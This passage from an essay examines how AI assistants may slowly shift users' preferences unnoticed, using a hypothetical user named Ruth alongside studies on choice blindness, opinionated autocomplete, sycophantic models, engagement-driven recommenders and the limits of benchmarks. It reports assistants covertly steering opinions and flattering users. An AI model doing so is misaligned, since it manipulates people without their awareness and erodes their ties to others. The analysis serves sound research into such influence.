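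The effect also occurs with opinions we might expect people to know well. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a trick questionnaire that reversed two of each person's answers on moral questions. Sixty-nine per cent of people missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers on issues that divided left from right during a Swedish general election. People detected no more than 22 per cent of the changes.

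A swap can also influence later choices. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), people rated faces and chose between them a second time. They gave higher ratings to faces they had rejected but believed they had chosen, and were more likely to choose those faces.

People's memories can also change to match an altered answer. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people watched a short film and answered questions about it, and the researchers secretly altered some of the answers. Later, people answered questions about the film again from memory. When they had missed an alteration, their new answer differed from their original one in 70 per cent of cases, nearly always in the direction of the alteration. They also gave a different answer in 19 per cent of cases where the original had not been altered, so some error is normal.

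An assistant with memory could give Ruth similar false feedback without anyone intending it. Its note from March records that she prefers not to discuss family problems with friends. If an answer in June begins "since you'd rather keep this from your friends", she might accept the description, find reasons for it and later remember always having felt that way. None of these experiments used an assistant's notes, so this is only a possibility.

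The effect on later choices also varies. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina, unlike the Swedish research. People were also less confident in altered answers than in untouched ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, so they may have kept some trace of their original view. In *Depolarizing American voters*, false feedback made people see themselves as more open to the other side's candidates, "at least momentarily". These experiments are good evidence that people don't check their choices closely against memory, but all the swaps took place within one session, so they can't show how well people track a preference that changes over a year.

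### Expecting present tastes to last

Ruth has little reason to check her preferences if she expects them to stay the same. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 adults and found that people of all ages expect this. In the study of preferences, 7,130 people named their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday, and their best friend. The researchers randomly assigned some to report whether each had been the same ten years earlier, and the others to predict whether each would be the same ten years later.

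They then compared, for example, how much change 30-year-olds predicted over the next decade with how much 40-year-olds reported over the last one. People predicted less change than those a decade older reported. The gap was smaller among older people but still present in those over 50.

Part of this gap may arise because people predict each favourite separately. Berreby reports an objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg that a person can expect to change and still reasonably predict that each particular favourite will stay the same. If each of the five favourites has a 30 per cent chance of changing, "the same" is the best guess for every one, so a person would predict no changes, although on average 1.5 will occur.

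The paper's supplement contains a partial check on this objection. People originally answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which let them express doubt. On that scale the effect was still statistically significant, but its standardised size was only 0.06, compared with 0.19 after the researchers reduced the answers to "same" or "different". The objection therefore doesn't seem to explain all of the illusion, but it may explain most of it.

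The researchers also asked 170 people what they would pay for concerts. One group said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years, while the other would pay only $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago play today. Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, considers this comparison unfair, because the second group may have seen the old band many times or disliked its later albums.

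His main criticism is that Quoidbach and colleagues never followed the same people to see how much they changed. For personality, they did compare their results with an American survey that had tested 3,808 adults twice, about nine years apart. The survey's two tests agreed at 0.52, on a measure where 1 would mean no change. In Quoidbach's study, people's current and remembered personalities agreed at 0.51, and their current and predicted personalities at 0.65. So people seemed to remember about the right amount of change and predict too little. However, the survey used a different personality questionnaire, and individuals can be badly wrong about themselves even when the group is right on average.

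Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used an 18-year survey that followed the same Americans throughout. Halfway through, people rated their current life satisfaction, recalled what it had been ten years earlier and predicted what it would be ten years later. Harris and Busseri compared these answers with the ratings people gave nine years earlier and nine years later, and concluded that most people were accurate or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson analysed the same data in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* and concluded that people expect too little change. Both papers measured life satisfaction, not a preference like Ruth's.

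### When the scale itself moves

Ruth could try to avoid these problems by rating herself every year, but the meaning of her ratings might change. Suppose she rates her closeness to her friends at 7 out of 10 in January, when she rings them several times a week. By December she rings them once a fortnight and has come to think of that as close. She gives another 7, so her ratings don't show the change. Researchers who study illness call this response shift. A patient who has adapted to a disability may rate their quality of life as highly as before, although they can do much less.

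A shift in people's standards can also make something seem to have changed when it has not. If Ruth comes to judge her friends against the assistant, as people in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues may have done, she may rate them lower even though they are the same.

Researchers sometimes deal with response shift by asking people to rate their earlier state again by their current standard. This relies on memory, which brings back the problem of reconstruction. Questions about particular cases are safer. An answer to "Whom would you tell first if your landlord raised the rent?" is less likely to change in meaning over time than an answer to "How close are you to your friends?"

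### Whether people noticed the influence of AI

The most direct evidence comes from writing assistants that suggest the next words as a person types. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant configured to favour one side. A survey afterwards found that these people's opinions had moved towards the assistant's. Most didn't notice the assistant's bias or realise that it was influencing them, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

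*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two further experiments that Sterling Williams-Ceci, Naaman and others published in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote without help, some read a list of the AI's arguments beforehand, and some received suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing. Those who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote without help. Reading the list had a weaker effect. About 30 per cent of the people who received suggestions accepted none of them, but their attitudes still moved.

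For the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, felons' voting rights, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People with the biased assistant moved from their earlier positions towards the AI's, and people without it did not. Most users nevertheless called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and strongly denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

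People could know that their opinion had changed and still deny the assistant's influence, if they attributed the change to their own reflection. They would then have no reason to be more cautious with the assistant next time. The experiments measured only short-term effects, and the researchers don't know whether repeated use would strengthen them.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) may explain why people feel in control. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already selected the ideas they could consider. Ruth could be in the same position when an assistant suggests a long walk, an early night or a film at home. She chooses freely among them, but nothing reminds her that she could also see a friend.

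People may also mistake agreement for fairness. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that participants in other experiments often called sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest" when the models had only repeated the participants' views.

### Whether warnings help

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others right after. Neither reduced the shift in participants' attitudes, which surprised the researchers because similar warnings had helped against misinformation.

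Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, did find a benefit from warnings. Participants played doctors diagnosing a fictitious disease from pictures of tissue, using a simple rule such as whether a sample contained more dark cells than light ones. They classified 60 samples with help from an AI system that made systematic errors, then 25 samples alone. In the first experiment, with 175 students, those told that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time copied fewer of its errors than those told it was right 80 per cent of the time, and carried less of its bias into the samples they judged alone. A general warning about AI errors and biases also worked in the second experiment. In the third, people who had both the warning and the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

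These results may differ because people could check their judgments in only one case. Someone warned while examining tissue can look again and count the dark cells, but someone warned while writing about the death penalty has no such test. Ruth is more like the writer. A warning that "this assistant may affect what you want" would give her a reason to be careful, but she still wouldn't know which of her wishes to doubt.

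People may not reject an assistant's influence even when they know specifically how it affects them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write political paragraphs with and without AI, and 11,091 others judge the writers from those paragraphs. AI help made writers seem more opinionated, more competent and more privileged. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them. When the researchers trained models to reduce the distortions, users accepted the text less often. Ruth could likewise learn that the assistant was drawing her away from her friends, dislike this, and keep using it because it was kind and always available.

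### What people do notice

Users do notice when their assistant changes abruptly. In *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people with AI companions, surveyed 43 and analysed more than 41,000 posts and comments from an online forum for people with AI partners. People found changes by the company, such as new models and safety restrictions, more disruptive than the opinions of friends or the public. Many responded by rewriting their instructions to the companion or moving it to another service. In *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*, Jones (2026) reports that some users mourned GPT-4o when OpenAI retired it in February 2026.

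These people could compare their companion on Tuesday with how it had been on Monday, and others on the forum were describing the same change on the same day. Ruth has neither advantage when she herself changes slowly. The forum users' reactions are therefore evidence that people watch their companions closely, but not that they watch themselves as closely.

Some companion users reflect on how they have changed. Jones describes Chris Smith, a trucking manager in Oklahoma, who credits his ChatGPT companion with helping him eat better, pay off debt and become a more patient partner to his girlfriend. A woman named Abbey says talking to her companion helped her recover from an abusive relationship. She is working with a human therapist to cut her time with the companion from 15 hours a day to eight.

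Smith and Abbey can check the changes in debts and hours because those leave records. Smith's feeling that he is more empathetic is harder to check, and someone who believes a companion has improved him may remember his old self as worse than it was. Both also describe changes they welcome or are working on. People who had changed without noticing couldn't describe it to a reporter, so we can't tell from stories like these how common unnoticed change is.

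### What Ruth could check for herself

Ruth could keep dated notes, writing down each month her next ten troubles and whom she would most like to tell first, regardless of whom she actually told. She would not have to rely on memory, and asking about particular troubles would limit response shift. But she could learn little from one month's notes. Her drift from eight troubles in ten to three is less than half a trouble a month, and chance alone can change the count by more than that. Even if her preference stayed at eight in ten, she would count six or fewer about one month in eight. The difference between January and December would be much clearer, because if her preference had not changed, she would count three or fewer less than once in a thousand months.

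A user's old chats are dated and in her exact words, so she can check, for example, what she said about her sister in March. But they contain only what she chose to tell the assistant, often on bad days. The assistant's profile of her is less useful, because the software may rewrite it as she changes. A friend who has known her for years could tell her that she rings less often, but the friend sees only her behaviour, and the friend's memory has the same weaknesses as hers.

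She could also stop using the assistant for a while. A strong urge to return would be some evidence of how much she wants it, though she might simply miss a useful tool. The assistant had led her to take three fewer troubles in ten to her friends. If about a third of that effect faded in four weeks, as in the earlier example, her count would rise from three to four, which could easily be chance.

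A longer break would give a clearer result only if her old preference could return. If her friends had drifted away in the meantime, she might still not want to confide in them and wrongly conclude that the assistant had nothing to do with it. If she started wanting to ring them again, the cause might be the break or a better month. Her notes would show how much her preference had changed, but she couldn't learn from them or from the break what she would have wanted by December if she had never opened the app.

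## What the person would have wanted otherwise

A researcher who followed Ruth all year would face the same difficulty as Ruth, because only the total change is visible:

observed change = change the assistant caused + change that would have come anyway

In the earlier example, the total was five troubles in ten, and we assumed that three came from the assistant and two from Ruth's friends moving abroad. The split could also be five and none, or one and four, and her answers in January and December would not change with the split.

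The two parts can also offset each other. Suppose Ruth takes eight troubles in ten to a friend in January. She then joins a choir, and without an assistant she would take nine in ten to a friend by December. With the assistant, she still takes eight. Her preference looks unchanged, although the assistant has shifted it by one trouble in ten. A stable preference is therefore weak evidence that an assistant has had no influence.

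Causes can also overlap. Perhaps Ruth turned to the assistant mainly because her two friends had left, and if they had stayed she would have ended the year at seven, even with the assistant. Then the move accounts for four troubles (7 − 3) and the assistant for three (6 − 3), which add up to more than the five she actually changed by. The equation still holds, because the assistant's effect includes every change that needed the assistant. The remaining two troubles are only the change the move would have caused by itself.

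### How much people change anyway

Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) built *HorizonBench* to test whether AI models notice that a user's preferences have changed. To make the test realistic, they surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks to measure how often real people's preferences change. In each survey, people rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale, from eating spicy food to making sacrifices to help others. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, chose six preferences it might affect and rated those. In the next survey, they reported whether they had done it and rated the same six again.

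The researchers had complete ratings for 470 planned events that had happened or were under way. After 17.5 per cent of these events, two to five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points, and the moves averaged 3.64 points. That is nearly ten times the average shift in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which a sycophantic AI changed people's inclination to take advice from it, relative to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale.

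A trial can still detect the smaller effect because it averages over hundreds of people, so unrelated changes largely cancel out. For example, one person may come to like crowds after a festival while another comes to hate them. Ruth's changes can't be averaged this way, so the effects of a new job or a quarrel could easily hide the assistant's effect on her.

However, 17.5 per cent probably isn't a clean measure of how often events change people, because it depends heavily on the threshold for a change. With a threshold of two points instead of three, the figure rises to 45.7 per cent, and with four points it falls to 6.6 per cent. Li and colleagues also counted moves in either direction, so inconsistent answers add to the total. If inconsistency alone moved one rating in ten by three points or more, and the ratings moved independently of each other, at least two of the six would move that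 far after about 11 per cent of events, even if no event had changed anyone. If it moved only one rating in twenty that far, the figure would be about 3 per cent.

Cancelled plans could show how much preferences change without the event. People rated six preferences before a trip that never happened, then again two weeks later. The researchers excluded cancelled and delayed events from their estimate but released the data, so others could check this.

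The participants were also unusual, since nearly all were under 40 and 87 per cent worked in data annotation or AI training. They probably use AI systems more than most people, so an assistant could have caused some of the change that looks natural. They had also picked preferences they expected the event to affect, and those may change more than others. The study is good evidence that preferences can change a lot in two weeks, but it doesn't give a natural rate of change that a researcher could subtract from Ruth's.

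### Measuring people before they start

The simplest baseline is a measurement of what the person wanted before they first used an assistant. But researchers usually study people who already use one. In the month-long ChatGPT trial, 47 per cent of the participants Shi and colleagues analysed already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week. About a third used other general assistants, such as Gemini or Claude, more often than that. For many of them, months of use might already have shifted the preference recorded in the day 1 survey.

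A study that starts late misses part of the change. If a researcher first questioned Ruth in June, when she already took only six troubles in ten to a friend, the drop by December would appear to be three instead of five. If most of the influence comes in the first few conversations, as some of the trial results suggest, the researcher might find almost no change in someone whom the assistant had changed considerably.

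Some outcomes can't be measured before first use. Fang and colleagues first measured emotional dependence on ChatGPT after participants had used it for a week, since it makes little sense to ask people how much they need something they haven't tried. They also found that people who had used companion apps before the trial were more dependent on ChatGPT at the end, even after adjusting for that first measurement. Habits from the earlier apps may have carried over, or people who try companion apps may form such attachments more easily.

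Timing is another problem, because people may first turn to an assistant during an unusually bad week. Someone who gives an extreme answer on one day will probably give a more typical one the next time, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Fang and colleagues found that people who began with high loneliness or dependence scored lower at the end, and that people who had socialised a lot socialised less, but they acknowledge that regression to the mean could explain this. If the researcher questions Ruth in the week of the quarrel with her sister, when she would take only five troubles in ten to a friend instead of her usual eight, her drift by December will appear to be only two troubles in ten.

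Even a perfect measurement from before first use would count her friends' move abroad along with the assistant's influence.

### Comparing users with people who go without

A comparison group could show how much people change without an assistant, if researchers could find people just like Ruth who went without one.

People choose how heavily to use an assistant, and this can affect the results even when researchers assign them to conditions at random. In the ChatGPT trial, participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. Fang and colleagues found that those who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and socialising less with other people, even after adjusting for their starting levels. The extra time may have caused this, or a bad month may have caused both the loneliness and the long conversations.

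Adjusting for time spent doesn't necessarily make groups of users comparable. The researchers also assigned people to type to the chatbot or to speak to one of two voices. Those who typed averaged 4.35 minutes a day, and those who spoke to the more expressive voice averaged 6.16. When Fang and colleagues compared the groups at equal amounts of use, the voice users were less lonely and less dependent. But someone who types for six minutes a day is keener than most of the typing group, while someone who speaks to the expressive voice for six minutes is about average for theirs. Matching on time therefore compares keen typists with average voice users, and some of the difference in loneliness and dependence may come from differences between the people themselves.

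People who never use an assistant are an even less reliable comparison. As assistants spread, those who go without will become fewer and less typical. Some may distrust the technology, and others may already have plenty of people to talk to. Changes in their preferences may therefore be a poor guide to what Ruth would have done.

Assistants may also affect non-users through the people around them. If a non-user's friends start confiding in ChatGPT, they may call her less often, and she may get used to managing alone. Researchers who compare users with non-users would then mistake her change for one that would have happened without assistants, and underestimate the effect of assistants.

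Researchers could instead ask a random half of existing users to stop. Like a break that Ruth took on her own, this would miss any effect that lasts after people stop. Many people would probably refuse to stop for a year, and some of those who agreed would switch to another product.

The assistant's effect depends on what "without the assistant" means. If Ruth hadn't downloaded this app, she might have used a rival, posted on a forum or kept a diary. Her assistant's effect is zero compared with a rival that would have changed her just as much, but it might be large compared with a diary. A company deciding between two versions of its product needs to compare one assistant with another, while a government studying how assistants affect people needs something closer to the comparison with a diary.

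### Three estimates from one trial

Even with a comparison group, the ChatGPT trial's results depend on the baseline. Choosing AI rose by 11.6 points in the group that discussed personal topics and fell by 1.2 points in the group that discussed non-personal topics, so the estimated effect of personal topics is 12.8 points. This assumes that the personal group would also have fallen by 1.2 points if it had discussed non-personal topics.

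However, the two groups started at different levels, 31.6 and 20.2 per cent, so a researcher could reasonably make other assumptions about where the personal group would have ended the month.

| Assumption about the personal group | Share choosing AI on day 28 without personal topics | Effect of personal topics |
|---|---|---|
| It would have stayed where it began | 31.6% | 11.6 points |
| It would have changed as much as the non-personal group | 30.4% | 12.8 points |
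| It would have ended level with the non-personal group | 19.0% | 24.2 points |

The choice depends on why the groups differed on day 1. If the difference came from chance variation in that day's answers, the groups should have converged, and the third row is closer to the truth. If it came from who stayed in the trial, the gap would have lasted, and the second row is better. Statisticians call this disagreement Lord's paradox.

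Shi and colleagues used a statistical model that adjusted for starting preferences. They found that the odds of choosing AI at the end were 3.03 times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group. The odds are the share who would choose AI divided by the share who wouldn't. Ignoring day 1 and comparing only the final answers gives almost the same ratio:

- personal group on day 28: 43.2 ÷ 56.8 = 0.761
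- non-personal group on day 28: 19.0 ÷ 81.0 = 0.235
- ratio of the two: 0.761 ÷ 0.235 = 3.2

Comparing how much each group's odds changed over the month gives a ratio of only 1.8. These comparisons are rough because the model also accounted for whether people typed or spoke, but they show that the adjustment removed little of the starting gap. One possible reason is that people who give the same yes-or-no answer on a single day can still differ in how open they are to confiding in AI.

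The starting gap was large and many people were missing from the analysis. Both make a lasting difference more likely, so 12.8 points is a safer estimate than 24.2. All three estimates are in the same direction.

None of these figures is the effect of having an assistant, because everyone in the trial used one. Suppose people without any chatbot would have become 3 points more likely to choose AI that month, perhaps because it was in the news so much. Then personal conversations raised the share choosing AI by 8.6 points, and non-personal conversations lowered it by 4.2. If people without a chatbot would instead have become 3 points less likely to choose AI, personal conversations raised the share by 14.6 points and non-personal conversations raised it by 1.8. We can't tell from the trial which of these is true. The trial does measure the effect of what people talked about, which is useful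 to a developer, but we can't infer from that what Ruth would have wanted if she had never opened the app.

### Predicting the natural course

If no suitable comparison group exists, a researcher could try to predict how a person would have changed. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to do this for the software that chooses what people see in a feed, so that designers could estimate how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it.

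The method needs to define how preferences would change without the recommender's influence, which the researchers call natural preference shift. Ideally, this is how someone's preferences would develop if they could see all available content and choose freely from it. Nobody can observe such a person, so the researchers instead used a recommender that picks items at random. Its choices still affect people, but it isn't steering them towards anything.

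The estimate takes four steps:

1. Collect records of which lists of items users saw and which items they chose.
2. Assume a rule that links preferences to choices. In this case, the more someone values an item, the more likely they are to choose it, according to a fixed formula.
3. Train a model to estimate a user's next preferences from their history, so that the rule reproduces the choices the user actually made.
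4. Simulate users with a random recommender, adding each simulated choice to the history before predicting the next one.

The result is an estimated natural path, which the researchers compare with the path under the real recommender:

distance = sum over chosen items of (value to the user as they became − value to the user as they would have been)

The distance is large if the user now enjoys items that they wouldn't have valued otherwise.

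The researchers tested this on simulated users, because nobody knows a real person's true preferences well enough to check the results. One recommender, trained to maximise long-term engagement, drove the users towards a single preference. With random recommendations, the same users tended to drift the other way. Measuring from the users' starting preferences would therefore have understated the recommender's effect, just as Ruth's choir would hide the effect of her assistant.

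Comparing the researchers' scores shows how accurate the method is. For the recommender that maximised engagement, the true distance from the natural path was 8.58, but the method estimated only 3.53. For a second recommender, which they penalised during training for changing its users, the true distance was 0.71 and the estimate was 1.54. The method correctly identified which recommender changed people more, which is what a designer needs when choosing between them. But it missed more than half of the larger effect and more than doubled the smaller one, so it would be a poor way to measure how much of Ruth's drift her assistant caused.

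These results also come from favourable conditions. In the main tests, the researchers gave the method the correct rule for how users choose, although its predictions stayed fairly accurate when they made the rule somewhat wrong. Carroll and colleagues expect real people to change in more complicated ways, for example because their beliefs about the world change, and a model might need much more data to capture this. They also say the records should come from many different recommenders, because the model has to predict how people would respond to one they have never used.

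The method is even harder to apply to an assistant, because a random list of videos is still a usable feed but random replies don't make a conversation. Any assistant that Ruth could talk to has some manner, and the trial by Kirk and colleagues found that an assistant's manner affects how people feel about it. A feed also records the items a user passed over, whereas Ruth's assistant has no record of the evenings when she rang a friend instead.

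The assistant's stored profile is also a poor starting point, because it may already reflect the assistant's influence. Suppose that by June the profile includes the March note about keeping family problems from friends, along with months of late-night conversations. A model predicting what Ruth would want without the assistant would treat all this as part of her character. It might predict that by December she would have taken only three troubles in ten to a friend even without the assistant. Since she does take three, the assistant's estimated effect would be zero.

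Carroll and colleagues avoid this problem in their later paper about Bob and the conspiracy theories by stipulating which of Bob's states is the natural one, the state he returns to if the system does nothing. A researcher studying Ruth has no such stipulation to rely on.

HorizonBench gives some idea of how well current models can work out even a person's present preferences. Li and colleagues generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users, whose preferences changed after events such as a new job. The users mentioned the event without necessarily saying what they now wanted. The researchers then asked 25 models which of five replies suited the user's current preferences. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Every model chose the reply that matched the outdated preference more often than it would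 have if its errors had been spread evenly across the four wrong replies.

The researchers made the questions difficult by keeping only those that five models got wrong without the conversation history. On a sample of 200, two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 28.5 and 63.5 per cent. In a simpler version, three people saw only the old preference, the user's profile and what the user had said about the event, and a majority of them picked the intended new preference on 87 per cent of 60 questions. So people can often predict a change once someone has identified the event that matters. But a language model had written each event to cause a particular change, and real events don't come with an intended effect. Predicting what Ruth would want now if she had never used the assistant is harder than either task, and nobody can check the answer.

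Ruth could also make the prediction herself. Participants in the 13-week study forecast their own ratings for each later survey, which will let researchers test how well people do this. A forecast made before she first opened the app would be free of the assistant's influence, but it would leave out anything she couldn't foresee, such as her friends moving abroad. A forecast made in June could account for the move, but by then the assistant might have influenced how she saw her friends. People in the research on the end of history illusion tended to expect their tastes to stay the same. If Ruth did too, and didn't foresee the move, she would have predicted in January that she would still take eight troubles in ten to a friend in December. A researcher who used that as the baseline would attribute her whole drift of five troubles in ten to the assistant.

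## Why tests of single conversations miss slow change

A company that is about to release an assistant can't wait a year to find out how it changes people like Ruth, so the company tests what the assistant writes instead. Testers send the model thousands of messages, and people or other language models score the answers, for example on whether they are accurate, dangerous or sycophantic.

### What a test scores

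A test's unit of evaluation is what it scores, such as one answer or one conversation. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) describes a test in which a language model plays the user and plans each message to steer the conversation towards moves that the test's designers chose in advance. This catches problems that appear only after several turns, but it scores each conversation separately.

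Suppose Ruth asks every Friday how to spend the weekend, and the assistant suggests a walk, an early night or a film at home. A tester who read any one of these answers would pass it, because each is sensible and kind. The tester would have to read forty weeks of answers together to see that the assistant has never mentioned a friend.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give the example of a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others can't be trusted. Each reply may acknowledge the person's distress, offer a plausible interpretation and break no rule. Over many sessions, though, the assistant may learn which explanations the person accepts and keep confirming the same story. This is an illustration, and they don't claim that it happens in every system. Their main point is that a company can't conclude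 from a sample of acceptable replies that months of use are safe. A test with several turns has the same weakness if the testers label only the last reply.

The timing of messages matters too. Mitchell and colleagues compare someone who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation with someone who mentions them once a week for ten weeks. The first person may just be exploring the subject, while the second may be in more danger. Both produce about the same amount of text, so a test that ignores dates would treat them alike.

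A stricter test could measure the effect on people directly. Suppose a company rejects any assistant that shifts a typical user's preference by more than 0.1 standard deviations in a week. Ruth's assistant pushes hers by only 0.02 a week, so it would pass easily. But under the earlier formula for retention and feedback, her preference would shift by 0.20 standard deviations by the end of the year without feedback, and by 1.80 with it.

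### How many people it takes to detect a small push

To measure a push of 0.02, researchers could randomly assign people to use the assistant or not, and compare the two groups' average preference after a week. But the averages would also differ by chance, typically by about √(2/n) standard deviations if each group has n people.

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 times that size, because chance alone produces such a gap only one time in twenty. For a trial to reach this threshold 80 per cent of the time, the true effect, d, has to be about 0.84 times that size above it. This gives the number of people each group needs:

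- d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)
- n = 2 × 2.8² ÷ d², or about 16/d²

For an effect of 0.2, each group needs 16 ÷ 0.04 = 400 people. For an effect ten times smaller, 0.02, each group needs a hundred times as many, 16 ÷ 0.0004 = 40,000.

The table applies this rule to Ruth's two possible paths.

| Length of trial | People per group, without feedback | People per group, with feedback of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
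| 1 week | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 weeks | 3,400 | 2,400 |
| 12 weeks | 800 | 220 |
| 26 weeks | 450 | 35 |
| 52 weeks | 400 | Fewer than 10 |

A longer trial needs fewer people because the shift has had more time to build up. Telling the two paths apart would take about 80,000 people per group after four weeks, but only about 1,000 after 12 weeks.

Researchers can reduce these numbers by asking people about their preference before the trial starts. If answers at the start and end correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first answer removes about half of the variation between people, so each group can be about half as large. But if people dropped out at the rate they did in the month-long ChatGPT trial, researchers would have to recruit more than 1,000 per group to finish with 400.

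The calculation also assumes that the assistant affects everyone about equally. If one user in ten shifts by 0.2 and the others don't shift, the average effect is 0.02, and the trial needs 40,000 people per group even after a year. Looking separately at the people most likely to be affected would help, but researchers have to choose them in advance. If they search through many subgroups afterwards, some will appear to have changed by chance.

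A large company has enough users to detect a shift of 0.02 standard deviations in a week. It might still ignore the result, because the shift would move a typical person only from the 50th percentile to about the 50.8th. But whether the shift is trivial depends on how much of it lasts and how much the next 51 weeks add.

### Why early ratings mislead

Companies collect reactions from large numbers of users and use them to train models and choose between versions. Mitchell and colleagues note that the usual training methods consider only people's immediate preferences and don't penalise a model for making those preferences worse over time. First-session ratings are a poor guide even to later ratings. In the four-week British trial, the warmer AI's lead shrank over time.

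Accurate ratings can also miss gradual harm. Ruth may rate every answer highly, and mean it, while she gradually stops ringing her friends. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that one-off comparisons between answers are good evidence of immediate quality but poor evidence of delayed effects such as regret or over-reliance. It notes that families of people harmed by chatbots usually describe weeks of growing reliance, withdrawal from other people and lost sleep, rather than a single catastrophic reply.

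A/B tests can also mislead the company running them. The company gives a new version to some users, keeps the old version for others, and compares how much each group uses the product and how they rate it. If the new version makes Ruth less inclined to ring a friend, she will open the app more often, and the company would normally take the extra use as a sign that the new version is better. Running the experiment for a year wouldn't correct this, because use could increase whether the new version helps her more or displaces her friends. To tell the difference, the company would have to ask her about something other than the app.

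The sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 shows how these signals can fail together. According to OpenAI, the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which probably weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The automated tests looked good, and users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead. The change was so obvious that users noticed within days. An update that made the model only slightly more agreeable could have passed the same checks without anyone complaining.

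### Memory benchmarks reward following the user

Some tests, called memory benchmarks, do cover weeks or months of a user's life. Their tasks measure whether an assistant remembers the user and keeps up when the user's preferences change, but not whether the assistant helped cause the change.

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) builds 200 artificial users from more than a million anonymised records of social media activity and gives each one a 30-day history of posts, messages, chatbot conversations and calendar entries. In one task, the model ranks 16 posts and scores well if it puts first the post that the user will soon respond to positively. In others, it answers the user's questions and fails if it relies on an expired preference. The best of eight configurations, which used Claude Opus 4.8, scored 53.7 per cent overall.

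If a user responds to posts about cosmetic surgery because the feed has shown them for weeks, the model still earns full marks for showing another. Jiang and colleagues consider "algorithmic exposure" as one explanation of a preference when they build the artificial users and decide whether a preference reflects a deeper motive, but it doesn't affect any of the scores. The benchmark does penalise a system that keeps returning to the same interest, which might stop a feed from becoming too narrow, but it doesn't penalise the system for having created the interest.

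*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the same gap. It tests AI agents on tasks such as ordering deliveries and booking travel for 56 fictional users with more than 2,000 preferences. Between tasks, a user may gain, lose or change a preference, and the agent has to work this out from the user's conversations and orders. Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded only about half the time. The preferences change according to a script, whatever the agent does, so the test can't detect an agent that would cause them to drift.

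In *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the assistant sometimes causes the change in what a user wants. Four simulated users have 99 sessions with an assistant over four simulated months. Five times, something the assistant did has an unwelcome result, and the user wants it to behave differently from then on. For example, a user whose assistant sent a message too early might want to approve messages first. But the researchers wrote these episodes in advance and replay them identically for every system, so the score measures how well each assistant adapts to a change it had no part in. *HorizonBench* (Li and colleagues) ties every change to an event in the user's life, so the assistant is never the cause.

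Two other tests come closer. Xiang and colleagues include questions on which the assistant should set a stored preference aside, for example because the answer is a matter of fact. *CAPTURE* (2026) presents a system designed to distinguish a real change in a user's preferences from a false entry in the assistant's memory. In both, the user's actual preference is the right guide whenever a preference is relevant. If the assistant had taught Ruth to prefer quiet weekends alone, that would now be her actual preference, and neither test would count it as a failure.

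Developers therefore have a reason to build assistants that spot Ruth's drift early and adapt to it well. This is useful if her life has changed, but if the assistant caused the drift, one that scores higher on these benchmarks will be better at reinforcing its own influence.

### Simulating a month of use

Researchers can also simulate the user's side of a long relationship and let it respond to the assistant. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, did this with a framework they call TSJ, for Theater, Stage and Judge. Their simulated users are children, teenagers and adults under 30. They tested six models on 24 kinds of risk, including emotional dependence, and gave each simulated user a low, moderate or high level of psychological vulnerability. This made 432 trials of 30 simulated days each. Each day runs as follows:

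1. A language model writes three possible events, and a partly random process picks one that suits the user's state of mind.
2. Another model plays the user and talks to the assistant for up to seven turns.
3. A third model condenses the conversation into notes. The next day, the software gives the assistant the three most relevant notes as its memory.
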